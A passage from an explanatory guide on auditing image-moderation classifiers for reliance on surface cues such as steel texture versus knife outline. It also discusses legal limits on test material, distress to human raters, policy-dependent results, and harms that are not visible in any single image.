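where $O$ is 1 for a knife and 0 for a ruler, and $S$ is 1 for steel and 0 for cloth. In the example, $\beta_0$ is 0.05, $\beta_1$ is 0.20, $\beta_2$ is 0.55 and $\beta_3$ is 0.10, which add up to the 0.90 for a steel knife. With this coding, $\beta_1$ is the outline effect for cloth-covered objects only, so it is lower than the average effect of 0.25. The auditor can then add terms for skin area, gender and background. An interaction between surface and gender, for example, would show whether steel raises the flag rate more when a man is holding the object.

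Abdel Magid and colleagues also show why it helps to have a measure that doesn't depend on a harm classifier. When they used a reward model called PickScore to adjust generated pictures, the share that a nudity classifier flagged rose 2.7 times as much for women as for men. The classifier might have been stricter with women, but the exposed-skin ratio also rose 2.3 times as much for women, so the classifier's bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

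### Material that an auditor cannot collect or simulate

The audit has to exclude sexual images of children, which are illegal to make or possess in most countries. In many of them the ban extends to computer-generated images. An auditor cannot assume that research is exempt and needs legal advice for every country where the work takes place. Meta's rules, which are not law, cover both real children and non-real depictions with a human likeness, including art, AI-generated content and dolls. Using altered or artificial images therefore does not solve the problem. Any testing should be left to organisations with legal authority to handle such material.

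The risk also affects auditors who never look for this material. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier research that found child sexual abuse images in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of AI-generated pictures. Anyone who downloads a large set of images for an audit should first find out how its publishers screened it.

For other harms, collecting real images may be lawful but still wrong. For example, copying intimate photographs for a test when they were shared without consent would repeat part of the harm. Actors, props and stage blood can replace some real material, but the policy may treat the substitute differently. Hive groups obviously fake blood with animal blood and blood in medical settings, not with bleeding wounds, so a gore model that does not treat fake blood as a real wound may be correct.

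### Distress to the people who rate the pictures

A human baseline for gore or violence requires people to look at disturbing pictures, many of them in several versions. Some platforms let moderators turn pictures grey or blur them, but this may not protect raters from distress. In one experiment, 309 online workers acted as content moderators and judged 32 pictures, 24 of them disturbing. Each worker was randomly assigned to see the pictures in colour, in greyscale or blurred. All three groups reported similar increases in anxiety, changes in mood and numbers of unwanted memories of the pictures.

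In a second experiment, 365 people chose the format themselves, and 70% kept the unaltered pictures. Those who chose greyscale or blur did no better and rated their unwanted memories as somewhat more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen those formats. Both experiments used a single short session and a fixed level of blur, so they don't show what happens to professional moderators over months. But an auditor has no good reason to treat the greyscale and blurred versions as safer for raters.

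Altering the pictures hardly changed people's judgements either. In the first experiment, people identified an average of 13.6 of the 14 clear violations in colour, 13.4 in greyscale and 13.5 with blur. The researchers had chosen those 14 because people agreed about them in every format, so the result is weak evidence about borderline pictures. It does suggest that raters may not need to see every version of a clear violation.

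The surest way to protect raters is to show them fewer disturbing pictures. Auditors can study many questions about cues with harmless objects and staged scenes. Raters should know beforehand what they will see and be free to stop.

### Policies that change and harms outside the picture

An audit result applies only to the policy used in the audit. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* tests classifiers under five AI-written policies of increasing strictness. The most permissive allows hateful drawings unless they include something like a call to attack a specific person. The next bans hate-group symbols in propaganda, but allows a Nazi flag in a museum exhibit and a swastika in a Hindu, Buddhist or Jain setting. A classifier that flags every swastika by its outline would wrongly flag permitted hateful drawings under the first policy and museum or religious images under the second.

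Even one company can have different rules for the same picture. Meta's *Violent and Graphic Content* policy for ordinary posts bans videos of visible innards in non-medical contexts. The advertising version bans images of innards even in health warnings, such as those on cigarette packs. Flagging such a warning would be right for an advertisement but probably wrong for a post. After a policy change, the auditor may be able to keep the photographs and recorded scores, but has to decide again which combinations should be flagged.

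Some harms are not visible in any single image. Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy bans intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them, but an image shared with consent may have identical pixels. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) covers pictures that are harmful only in combination. Moderation tools from OpenAI, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent caught between 10% and 30% of the unsafe combinations, even though they received each combination as a single image. GPT-5.4 caught 76%. An outline and texture audit of the separate pictures could not reveal this failure, because none of them should be flagged on its own.

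### What an audit result can justify

The knife example would justify the narrow claim that, at the deployed threshold, on these photographs and under this policy, a steel surface raised the flag rate by about 60 points and a knife's outline raised it by about 25. If people labelled the same photographs correctly and the controls gave the expected results, the platform would have good reason to change how it uses the classifier. It could send flagged pictures of steel objects to human reviewers, or collect more training photographs of steel tools that are not knives.

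The scores can help the auditor choose between remedies. If steel knives nearly always score higher than steel rulers, a higher threshold may prevent most of the wrong flags, though the auditor has to check how many more cloth-covered knives it would miss. If the scores overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them well and the classifier needs different training.

The audit would not justify estimating how often the classifier is wrong on the platform, because the four combinations are equally common in the test but very unequally common in real posts. It also would not show that the classifier cannot recognise the outline of a knife. The outline effect of 25 points shows that the classifier responds to something about the form, though the steel texture may count for more.

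A platform that retrains its classifier after an audit should test it on new photographs of different knives and rulers. A classifier trained on the audit photographs could learn to label them correctly and still flag other steel objects.
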